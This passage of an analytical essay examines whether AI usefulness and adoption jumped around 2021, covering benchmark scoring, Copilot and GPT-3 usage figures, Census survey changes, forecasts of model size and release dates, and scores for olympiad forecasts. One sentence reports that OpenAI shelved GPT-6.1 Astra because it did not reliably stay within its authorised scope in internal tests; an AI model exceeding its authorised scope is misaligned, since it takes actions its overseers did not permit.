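A model can also cross the steep part without being larger. Wei and colleagues point out that the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks that GPT-3 had failed with 175 billion parameters. They suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons. If a model learns an ability either completely or not at all, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, even a small increase in size could happen to produce a jump.

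### What users need from a score

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored zero at arithmetic largely because the scoring was strict and the tests were short. The zeros therefore don't establish that these models had none of the ability, or that something new appeared in the larger ones. But the larger models did get many more sums completely right, and a person who needs a sum has little use for one with a wrong digit. The smooth curve for edit distance is better for studying how the models improved, while the steep curve for exact answers is closer to what this person would notice. An argument that AI crossed a threshold in 2021 therefore can't rely on such zeros to show that a new ability appeared, but it can still appeal to a sharp rise in usefulness.

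Other users can do more with a partial answer. A programmer can often fix the faulty line in a Copilot suggestion that would get no credit on HumanEval. A user with an automatic way to check answers can also let the model try repeatedly, which greatly raised Codex's score. The level at which such a system becomes useful depends on the user, so two people who disagreed about whether Codex was useful could both have been right about their own work.

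Tasks also differ in length. To have an even chance of completing n steps, a model must get each one right with probability 0.5^(1/n), which is 87% for five steps, 93% for ten and 97% for twenty. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, models become able to complete longer tasks one after another, and overall usefulness need not jump in any one year. An increase in size as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3 could still take a model past many of these thresholds at once.

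## Whether the use of AI jumped

If the systems of 2020 and 2021 had passed a threshold of usefulness, many people should have started using them soon afterwards. Thompson's retrospective gives two figures that seem to show this: GPT-3 was producing 3.1 million words a minute, and Copilot was writing about 30% of new code in some programming languages. Both figures came from the companies behind the products, and neither is a count of users.

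### GPT-3's daily words

In March 2021, nine months after launching its API, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications used GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Thompson converted this to words a minute and described it as the rate throughout 2021, but OpenAI's figure was only the average as of March, and OpenAI said traffic was still growing.

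Total output is the number of users multiplied by the average number of words each generates. The total could have come from 4.5 million people generating 1,000 words each, or from 45,000 people generating 100,000 each. OpenAI published neither the number of users nor the average. An application might also request ten versions of an advertisement and show its user only the best one, which multiplies the words by ten without adding any readers.

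The number of applications is closer to a measure of adoption, but it depended partly on OpenAI, which reviewed every application before allowing it into production. Cost also limited use. VentureBeat mentioned a hobby site built on GPT-3 that considered closing because of a bill of at least $4,000 a month. The 300 applications show that businesses had found uses for GPT-3, but OpenAI's post has no earlier count for comparison.

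### Copilot's share of new code

The 30% figure comes from Axios' *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021), published on 27 October. An editor's note corrected the story to limit the figure to some programming languages. On 28 October, TNW's *GitHub claims its AI assistant is helping devs write 30% of their code* (2021) reported it as a share of all code on the platform, and added GitHub's clarification on 1 November. Thompson kept the restriction to some languages but called the figure a share of the new code written in 2021. Copilot came out on 29 June, so to write 30% of the year's code it would have needed to write about 60% of the code from July onwards.

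The correction settled which languages the figure covered, but not whose code. When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub (2022) reported that it was writing nearly 40% of code in popular languages such as Python "in files where it's enabled". The earlier 30% probably had the same denominator. If so, its share of all new code was

share of all code = share in Copilot's files × fraction of all code written in those files.

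If files with Copilot switched on contained 2% of new Python code, a 30% share of that code would be 0.6% of all new Python code.

Later figures have the same limitation. GitHub (2023) put Copilot's average share of its users' code at 27% in June 2022 and 46% in February 2023, with 61% for Java. The 27% is not comparable with the 30% of October 2021, which covered only some languages, so the lower figure is not evidence that Copilot had become less useful. The rise from 27% to 46% suggests that Copilot was contributing more to its users' code, but the share could have risen without any increase in the number of users.

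GitHub reported that more than 1.2 million developers took part in the Copilot preview over its first year, even though it had limited the number of places at launch. According to Axios, half of those who had tried Copilot by October 2021 were still using it. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reported that developers accepted only about 26% of its suggestions, but a programmer can easily ignore a bad suggestion. The retention figure is some evidence against Christiano's view that Codex was "still not useful", but these users had asked to join a free trial and were probably keener than the average programmer.

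Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, made an estimate that does not depend on GitHub's own figures. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on millions of contributions to public projects. Because the classifier makes mistakes, they corrected the share it flagged:

estimated AI share = (d − f) / (h − f),

where d is the share of functions flagged, h is the share of AI-written functions that the classifier catches, and f is the share of human-written functions that it flags by mistake.

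AI's estimated share of new code by US programmers was about zero in 2020. It rose abruptly around the Copilot preview in 2021, and again around the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It was only about 5% in 2022 but reached nearly 30% by the end of 2024, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. So some programmers started using AI in 2021, but most of the growth came later.

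The early part of this series is the least certain. If h is 90%, f is 8% and the classifier flags 12% of functions, the estimate is 4.9%. If f is really 10%, the estimate falls to 2.5%. The same error would move an estimate of 30% only to 28%. The classifier also learned from functions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all newer than the Codex model Copilot used in 2021. The researchers counted only functions that a programmer had written or mostly rewritten in one go, so they may have missed many of the single lines that Copilot suggested.

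### The start of an S-curve

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, each user brings in others, and growth slows as the supply of likely users runs out. The usual formula is the logistic,

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where N is the share of people using the product, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the formula is almost the same as K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. The gap between the two, as a fraction of the exponential, is exactly N/K. When a product has reached 5% of its eventual users, the logistic is only 5% below the exponential, too small a difference for most surveys to detect.

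In this invented example, the logistic curve has a ceiling of 20% and an early growth rate that doubles use every year. The exponential curve grows by 80% a year, a rate chosen to match the first four values.

| Year | Logistic with a 20% ceiling | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 18.9% |
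| 6 | 15.2% | 34.0% |

A researcher with data up to year 3 could not tell the exponential from the logistic, yet by year 6 the exponential forecast would be more than double the logistic value. The logistic also looks like a jump to anyone who starts paying attention late. Use takes about two and a half years to rise from 1% to 4.5%, then more than doubles in the next two years, even though r and K stay the same throughout.

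This suggests a better test for a break in use. If K is known, ln(N / (K − N)) rises along a straight line with slope r, and the researcher can look for a change in that line as she would with a benchmark score. Nobody knows K early on, so she should try several values and trust only a break that appears with all of them. The 2021 figures for GPT-3 and Copilot can't be tested this way because each is a single value.

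### How a new question made use appear to jump

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. It originally asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", which, as the Economic Innovation Group points out, leaves out uses such as writing marketing material or organising accounts. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 3.7% at first to 4.6% at the start of 2024 and about 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and by the end of the year the share was about 18%.

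In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) calculated that use had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year before the change. The straight-line formula therefore puts the new figure nearly two years ahead of trend. The survey received about 20,000 responses each time, so a significance test would easily have rejected chance as the explanation. But the test cannot show whether firms' use of AI changed or only the Bureau's questions did.

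Two other series make a real jump of that size unlikely. The survey also asks whether firms expect to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that about 14% did just before the change and 21% just after it. Firms' expectations earlier in 2025 had been about right, so a real rise to 18% within three months would have surprised them. A separate survey of individuals found that the share of workers using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their jobs rose from 31% to 41% over the year to November 2025. Growth was fastest in the last quarter, so real use may have accelerated somewhat, but it came nowhere near doubling in a few months.

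The simplest way to splice the two Census series is to multiply all the old values by 1.8 (18/10). Another is to add eight percentage points to each. Both methods assume that use did not change between the last old survey and the first new ones, but they give very different histories.

| Treatment of the old series | September 2023 | December 2025 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.7% | 18% | 4.9-fold |
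| Multiply by 1.8 | 6.7% | 18% | 2.7-fold |
| Add 8 points | 11.7% | 18% | 1.5-fold |

The data do not support using one conversion factor for every kind of firm. Allen found that the new question raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Multiplying manufacturers' old figure of about 4.7% by 1.8 gives 8.5%, well below the 12.2% they reported under the new question. The same factor gives about 41% for professional services, above the 33% reported. Joining the two series reliably would require a period in which the Bureau asked comparable firms both questions, but the published series do not overlap.

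Keeping the old and new series apart is safer, as Poleg does in a chart that marks the change of question with a visible break. The old series grew about 2.7-fold in two years. The new one ranged between about 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). In a regression with separate terms for level and slope, the level term would absorb the effect of the new wording, and only a change in slope would be evidence of faster adoption. The level term would also absorb any real jump in November 2025, so the researcher would have to look for one in other data.

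Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, looked for a break in the trend using only responses to the survey's old wording. He found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, but he calls the result exploratory because he chose the date from the data. Fitting straight lines is also a problem, because adoption growing at a constant percentage rate from 3.7% to 10% would have sped up from about 2.3 to 3.9 points a year, which accounts for roughly half of the change he found.

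Changing what is counted can create a false jump just as easily. These four figures all describe the United States around the end of 2025.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, as reported by senior managers | 78% |

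The second figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and the others from Allen's note. Large firms use AI more and employ most workers, so weighting by employees raises the result. Someone who quoted the first figure one year and the last figure the next could report a fourfold rise even if AI use had not changed.

### 2021 or late 2022

The Census series begins too late to show whether use jumped in 2021 or with the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's user counts also start late. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the first, 100 million weekly users, in November 2023, a year after the launch. He announced 800 million in October 2025, which is three doublings in 23 months.

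*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text in consumer complaints, company press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases came from language models before and after ChatGPT's launch. Before the launch, the estimates stayed at about 1.5% for complaints and 2–3% for company press releases, which the researchers treat as false positives. The estimates began to rise steeply three to four months after the launch. The share for complaints reached 15.3% by August 2023 but only 17.7% a year later. If it had kept growing in a straight line, it would have reached about 34%. This looks like the top of an S-curve, although Liang and colleagues warn that text from newer models may be harder to detect.

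Their data start in January 2022, so they do not cover 2021. But a lasting jump in 2021 would have left use high at the start of 2022, and it was then too low to distinguish from false positives. The jump in the use of AI for writing is therefore better dated to late 2022, or more strictly to the first months of 2023. The evidence for a jump in 2021 is stronger in programming, because Daniotti and colleagues found a small rise around the Copilot preview. But AI's share of new functions grew by only about five percentage points up to 2022, compared with about 24 over the next two years.

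The timing also helps to separate the effect of better models from the effect of easier access. AI use in the texts that Liang and colleagues studied did not visibly rise after OpenAI ended the API's waiting list in November 2021, or after GPT-3.5 arrived in March 2022. It did rise within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although ChatGPT was built on a GPT-3.5 model. ChatGPT was free and needed no programming, and OpenAI had also trained it to hold a conversation. These changes arrived together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the rise can be explained without a sudden advance in the underlying model at that time.

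Use can also lag behind ability because outsiders have no access, as with AlphaFold 2 before its open-source release. A forecaster who dated progress in language models by their number of users would have put the change two and a half years after GPT-3.

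## Forecasts of the next model, and base rates for releases

Some people who saw GPT-3 expected a far larger model to follow almost at once. The machine-learning researcher Andy Jones made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020). Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

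### The overhang forecast

Jones reasoned mainly from budgets. He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion or so on capital equipment. He thought they could afford $1 billion or more for a model 100 times larger once executives stopped seeing language models as blue-sky research and started asking when they would turn a profit.

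He also thought the price of computing could fall. The $5 million estimate assumed chips that cost $10,000 each and performed 30 trillion operations a second. Spreading the price of the chips over a year gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A consumer graphics card running at its full rated speed would bring that down to $25. Jones doubted anyone could reach $25 but treated it as a useful lower limit.

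He listed several obstacles, some of which made his own deadline less likely. He thought methods for handling longer texts and for networking hundreds of thousands of chips might take more than months to develop. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold could exhaust the supply.

The supply problem was probably worse than he allowed. At 30 trillion operations a second per chip, training a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute in 100 days takes about 120,000 chips. A single company would have had to spend $1.2 billion on them, which by Jones's figures is more than two quarters of Nvidia's data-centre sales. It would have needed fewer of the newer chips, but it would still have had to order them, install them and get them working together.

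"Months" also has no obvious upper limit. Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had publicised a model with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones replied that he now found his post "shrill" and wished he had made more concrete predictions. Taking "months" to mean 18 at most, he still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger in that time, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. He had assumed that his reaction to GPT-3 was fairly typical, but he knew nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

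Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow us to score both versions of the forecast.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Full months after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.8 | 14 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 | 20 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 | 31 |
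| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 161 | 40 |

Jones's original forecast, with a limit of 18 months, expired in January 2022. The first model to exceed 100 times GPT-3's compute, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, came nearly two years later. That date could be wrong, because Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as low-precision, but the forecast also fails on the alternative dates. If GPT-4 used 50% more compute than estimated, it was the first to exceed the threshold, in March 2023. If both estimates are too high, the first model with a high-precision estimate above the threshold is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024.

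His revised forecast, a tenfold increase within eighteen months of April 2021, came closer. In October 2022, when that period ended, the largest published model in the table was PaLM, at about eight times GPT-3's compute. By parameter count, the forecast came true within two months, because Wu Dao 2.0 had exactly ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But Jones and his reader had been discussing compute, so it is fairer to count the forecast as a miss. By October 2022, OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, a much larger model, but had not yet revealed it.

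The forecast looks less extreme beside the trend people then believed in. Jones wrote that training compute was doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, would have taken 23 months from GPT-3's release, until late April 2022. His outer limit of January 2022 was only three months earlier. Growth turned out to be slower. From GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compute doubled about every 5.8 months, close to the six-month doubling that Epoch later found for the deep-learning era. Extending that six-month trend from GPT-3 would have put the hundredfold model in September 2023, and the model that eventually came continued the trend.

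Jones was right that large companies could afford such a model. Researchers later estimated that the hardware and energy for the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. For Gemini, that is about $52 per petaflop/s-day, within Jones's range of $25 to $1,000, though chips had improved since 2020. These estimates exclude salaries and spread the price of the chips over their working life, so a company needed far more money up front.

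### Why nobody built it sooner

Gwern, whose scaling hypothesis had led him to a similar view of what companies could afford, offered an explanation in 2021. He thought GPT-3 had reached the limit of what a company will spend on an ordinary computer-science project. A much larger model would need more than that, though still perhaps only a tenth of what a drug company spends on one failed drug. But in his view "no one at relevant corporations truly believes in scaling", and OpenAI was relying on its past success while it turned into a software business.

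This fits the lack of huge models in 2021, but Gwern was inferring companies' beliefs from what they published. About a year later, he wrote that Google's AI groups had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020. He thought DeepMind had done so fairly quickly, based on when it seemed to have started work on Gopher, a language model it published in December 2021. If so, at least one large laboratory was already scaling up when Gwern said that nobody believed in scaling.

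Chip shortages and the time needed to build a large system also explain part of the delay. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 161 times GPT-3's compute, but Epoch AI lists only 5.7 times as many chips for it (57,000 versus 10,000). Faster chips and longer training account for the rest of the increase. Even a company that fully believed in scaling in July 2020 could not have bought the chips that were available in 2023.

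### One hundred trillion parameters

The most widely repeated forecast of model size came from the chief executive of Nvidia, which made most of the chips used for AI. In a keynote on 12 April 2021, Huang (2021) said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and that he expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023. As "a very loose comparison", he said the human brain has 125 trillion synapses. The forum post *What if AGI is near?* cited the forecast as one reason to fear that AGI might be close. The post described such a model as 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, but a model with 100 trillion parameters would be about 571 times the size.

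Huang seems to have extended a straight line on a logarithmic chart. His slide runs from ELMo, a 2018 model with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The parameter count doubled 10.9 times in about 27 months, or once every two and a half months. At that pace, growing from 175 billion to 100 trillion takes 23 months. Counting from the day of the keynote gives March 2023.

Other figures in the same talk were reason to doubt the forecast. Huang said that a model with one trillion parameters would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer. If training time grows in proportion to parameters, a model with 100 trillion would take 25 to 33 years. Finishing in three to four months would require 100 such machines. Selene consisted of four of Nvidia's SuperPOD systems, which cost up to $60 million each, so 100 Selenes would cost up to $24 billion. Huang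 may have had in mind designs like Switch Transformer, which need much less computing for their size. He was also presenting new products for training giant models and told the audience that the world would need a lot of SuperPODs.

No laboratory is known to have released a language model with 100 trillion parameters by the end of 2023. If such a model used all its parameters on every input, training it on as much text as GPT-3 was trained on would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took less than a third of that.

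By then, parameter count had also become a worse measure of progress. In March 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on most tests, although training the two took similar amounts of compute. DeepMind concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. A common summary of the result is that a model should see about 20 tokens for each parameter. If N is the number of parameters, then with six FLOP per parameter per token,

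training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

By this rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been a model with about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for only ten times as many parameters. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need two quadrillion tokens of text and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly four million times GPT-3's compute. After Chinchilla, a laboratory that wanted the best model for its money had little reason to aim for Huang's number.

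A commenter on Jones's post made a smaller forecast of the same kind, saying he would not be surprised if Google released a model with a trillion parameters in 2020. Switch Transformer passed that size in January 2021, so the forecast was wrong by only weeks.

### When GPT-4 would arrive

On 18 June 2021, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* When the question closed that September, the median forecast from 37 users was 21 August 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 205 days after the median date. Measured from June 2021, the wait was about 50% longer than the median forecast implied.

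Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 1 January 2023, ten weeks before the announcement, so the site has no official score for it. A median forecast implies a 50% chance of a later date, so one late result cannot show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

OpenAI said in its launch video for GPT-4 that training had finished in August 2022, the month of the median forecast. The forecasters were therefore too early about the announcement but would have been almost exactly right about when the model existed. This was partly luck, since Barnett had not asked about training. The gap between training and announcement still matters for dating a jump. OpenAI had the model in August, and the public first used it unknowingly in February 2023, through Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.

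A later Metaculus question looks far more accurate, but its final median included everything the forecasters had learned up to the last moment. *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (dschwarz, 2022) opened on 27 December 2022, and the final median from 129 forecasters was 18 March 2023, four days after the actual announcement. In February, a Metaculus median for GPT-4's release was still in May.

Unlike Jones, who had expected too much growth too soon, one forecaster underestimated GPT-4's training compute. That February, a month before the release, the forecaster used published research on scaling to predict 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch's estimate.

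### A base rate from two events

Someone with no inside knowledge could have produced a date in June 2021 by counting earlier releases. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. That is two successors in 36 months. The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a release in the next month, if there has been none yet, never changes. If k is the number of successors so far and T the time in which they appeared, the estimated rate is

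λ = k / T = 2 / 36, or about 0.056 a month.

The chance of still waiting after t months is e^(−λt). Setting this to one half gives the median wait,

ln 2 / λ = 0.693 × 18 ≈ 12.5 months.

Counted from 18 June 2021, that wait would have ended in early July 2022, seven weeks before the Metaculus median and more than eight months before GPT-4 was announced. Even so, the model gives a 31% chance of a wait at least as long as the actual one, so GPT-4's date was not very surprising.

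Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing those limits by 36 months and converting each rate to a median wait gives a range from 3.5 months to 8.6 years, so the data would fit either a successor that autumn or one at the end of the decade.

One way to include this uncertainty is to average the forecast over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the data. If the forecaster starts with no idea even of the order of magnitude of the rate, the chance of still waiting after t months becomes

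(T / (T + t))^k.

The median wait is now 36 × (√2 − 1), or about 14.9 months, which puts the median date in mid-September 2022. The chance of a wait at least as long as the actual one rises to 40%. The median date is within a month of the Metaculus median, so the 37 forecasters did little better than a calculation that used only three dates.

A constant rate also doesn't account for the gap between releases growing from 8 months to 15, or for each model costing much more than the one before. A forecaster who expected the gaps to keep growing would have chosen a later date than either calculation gives. But with only two gaps, the increase might have been chance.

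### The same calculation with GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table compares the constant-rate formula's median forecast on the day of each earlier release with what followed.

| Forecast made on the release of | Successors so far | Months since GPT-1 | Median wait | Actual wait | Chance of waiting at least that long |
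|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 | 23.6 | 8.2 months | 33.5 months | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 57.1 | 13.2 months | 28.8 months | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 85.9 | 14.9 months | 12.9 months | 55% |

The method predicted GPT-4 far too early, GPT-5 too early and GPT-6 slightly late. The long waits for GPT-4 and GPT-5 lowered the estimated release rate just before a short gap to GPT-6. Based on all five successors in 98.8 months, the median wait for a GPT-7 is 13.7 months from GPT-6's release, which falls in late October 2027. The range for that median is narrower than in 2021 but still wide, from about 6 to 42 months.

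Forecasters also misjudged GPT-6's release date, this time by expecting it too late. In November 2025, Metaculus listed a median forecast of 27 May 2027 beside Barnett's old question. Another listing, beside dschwarz's question, gave 9 March 2027. Each median came from fewer than 20 people, and both accompanying ranges began after the actual release date. A constant-rate forecast made in mid-November 2025 would have given the end of February 2027, which was also too late, by about six months. As in 2021, the crowd and constant-rate forecasts were fairly close and missed in the same direction.

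All these calculations depend on how OpenAI names its models. The table omits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could have given either one a whole number. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 used 68 times as much as GPT-3. A forecaster who cares about ability should count something that depends less on naming, such as each tenfold rise in the record for training compute.

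### Models that never came out

The constant-rate formula assumes that the model will eventually appear. Barnett avoided this assumption by asking for a date conditional on OpenAI creating GPT-4. Companies sometimes shelve models they have planned or announced. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

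If q is the chance that a model never comes out, the chance of a release within t months is

(1 − q) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

At the 2021 rate, a one-in-five chance of cancellation raises the median wait for a release from 12.5 to 17.7 months. If the chance of cancellation is one half or more, there is no median wait, because the chance of a release never reaches 50%.

The next table lists some public forecasts of models and reported plans for them. It includes only models that have since come out, missed their dates or been dropped by their developers. It leaves out forecasts that people could revise until the day of release, including those on the later GPT-4 question.

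| Model | Forecast or planned date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times GPT-3's compute | January 2022 at the latest (Jones) | December 2023 | 22 months late |
| 100 trillion parameters | 2023 (Huang) | none known by the end of 2023 | missed |
| GPT-4 | 21 August 2022 (Metaculus) | 14 March 2023 | 7 months late |
| GPT-6 | 27 May 2027 (Metaculus) | 3 September 2026 | 9 months early |
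| Gemini 3.5 Pro | no date used here | shelved | not released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 (OpenAI's plan) | shelved | not released |

Although two of the six models in the table were shelved, the table can't be used to estimate a cancellation rate. Those two are included because their cancellation made the news, while hundreds of other models came out as planned and attracted no comment. Estimating q would require a list of plans made before anyone knew the outcome. The table does show that models can arrive early as well as late, and that a forecaster should leave some probability that a model will never be released.

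### How late news should move the estimate

A base rate is a starting point, and good evidence close to the event should soon outweigh it. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee, describes how traders on the play-money prediction market bet on whether GPT-4 would come out by various dates. In late 2022, traders were optimistic about a quick release, but they became less so early in 2023. On 9 March, Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said at an event that the release was imminent. The market jumped, and OpenAI announced the model five days later.

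Bayes' rule shows how large such a jump should be. It multiplies the odds before the news by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if the release is close than if it is not. By 9 March 2023, OpenAI had released two successors in the 57 months since GPT-1, so the constant-rate formula gives a chance of about 0.8% for a release within the next week. Suppose someone in Braun's position would make such a remark one time in five if the release was less than a week away, and one time in a thousand otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 200, and the chance rises from 0.8% to 62%. A trader who had already reached 10% because of earlier rumours should have gone to 96%.

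Those likelihoods are invented, but the true ratio was probably high, because Braun worked for OpenAI's closest partner, he was talking about one product, and so little time remained that a delay was unlikely. Huang also ran a company close to the laboratories, but he was describing a whole industry two years ahead, in a talk that promoted the hardware such models would need. He might well have said the same whether or not anyone was planning a model of that size, so his remark should have changed forecasts very little.

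The Bing chatbot was harder to interpret. When it appeared in February, people guessed correctly that it ran on GPT-4, but a prediction market on the question stayed at 50–60%. A capable chatbot was some evidence for GPT-4, though Microsoft could also have built one on an improved GPT-3.5.

Inside information did not always lead to a correct forecast either. The Manifold employee met a trader who claimed to know OpenAI's schedule, had bet everything on a release by a certain date, and lost when the launch allegedly slipped. If the story is true, the trader knew the plan but wrongly treated it as certain. Someone who learned in September 2026 that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the next month could have made the same mistake.

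## How the capability forecasts of 2020 and 2021 scored

Some forecasters in 2020 and 2021 predicted AI abilities rather than model release dates. Their forecasts ranged from scores on contest mathematics to the arrival of AGI. The olympiad forecasts by Yudkowsky and Christiano are the easiest to score because each is a single probability and we know the outcome.

### Two scores for one forecast

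The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

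In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A prediction market on the same question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. The Brier score is

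(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Christiano's score is (0.08 − 1)², or 0.85, and Yudkowsky's is (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. In base 2, Christiano's is log₂ 0.08, or −3.64 bits, and Yudkowsky's is −2.64.

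| Probability of gold | Brier score, gold | Brier score, no gold | Log score, gold | Log score, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Christiano) | 0.85 | 0.01 | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.71 | 0.03 | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Under both rules, forecasters can expect the best score if they state what they really believe. For the Brier score, suppose that a forecaster thinks the chance is q but states p. Her expected score is

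q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. The rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who had given gold a 0.1% chance would have a Brier score of 0.998, not much worse than Christiano's, but a log score of about −10.

Yudkowsky's forecast scored one bit better than Christiano's, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally beforehand would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano worked this out in advance but thought it would also be reasonable to update very little, since neither had considered the question carefully. Both scored worse than a 50% forecast would have, though a single outcome cannot show that 8% or 16% was unreasonable. Soon after Christiano posted the terms, one commenter reported betting a new market on the question down from 58% to 40%. Even at 40%, the market's Brier score would have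 been 0.36, much better than either man's.

The result also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Two Google systems had already solved harder problems than those five, one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad and one rated 30 in May 2025. An olympiad usually has two hard problems, and with a more typical set the same models might have missed gold. Christiano would then have won the comparison even though AI was no less capable. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and neither model did so in 2025.

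### Where the true values fall

Many forecasting questions ask for a number, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date, and forecasters answer with a probability distribution. The log score can then compare the forecast with a flat one that treats every value in the question's range as equally likely:

log score = log(forecast density at the true value / flat density).

If a question allows answers from 0 to 100, a flat forecast has a density of 0.01 per point. A forecast with a density of 0.04 at the true value scores ln 4, or 1.4, and one with a density of 0.002 there scores ln 0.2, or −1.6. A score above zero means the forecast did better than the flat one.

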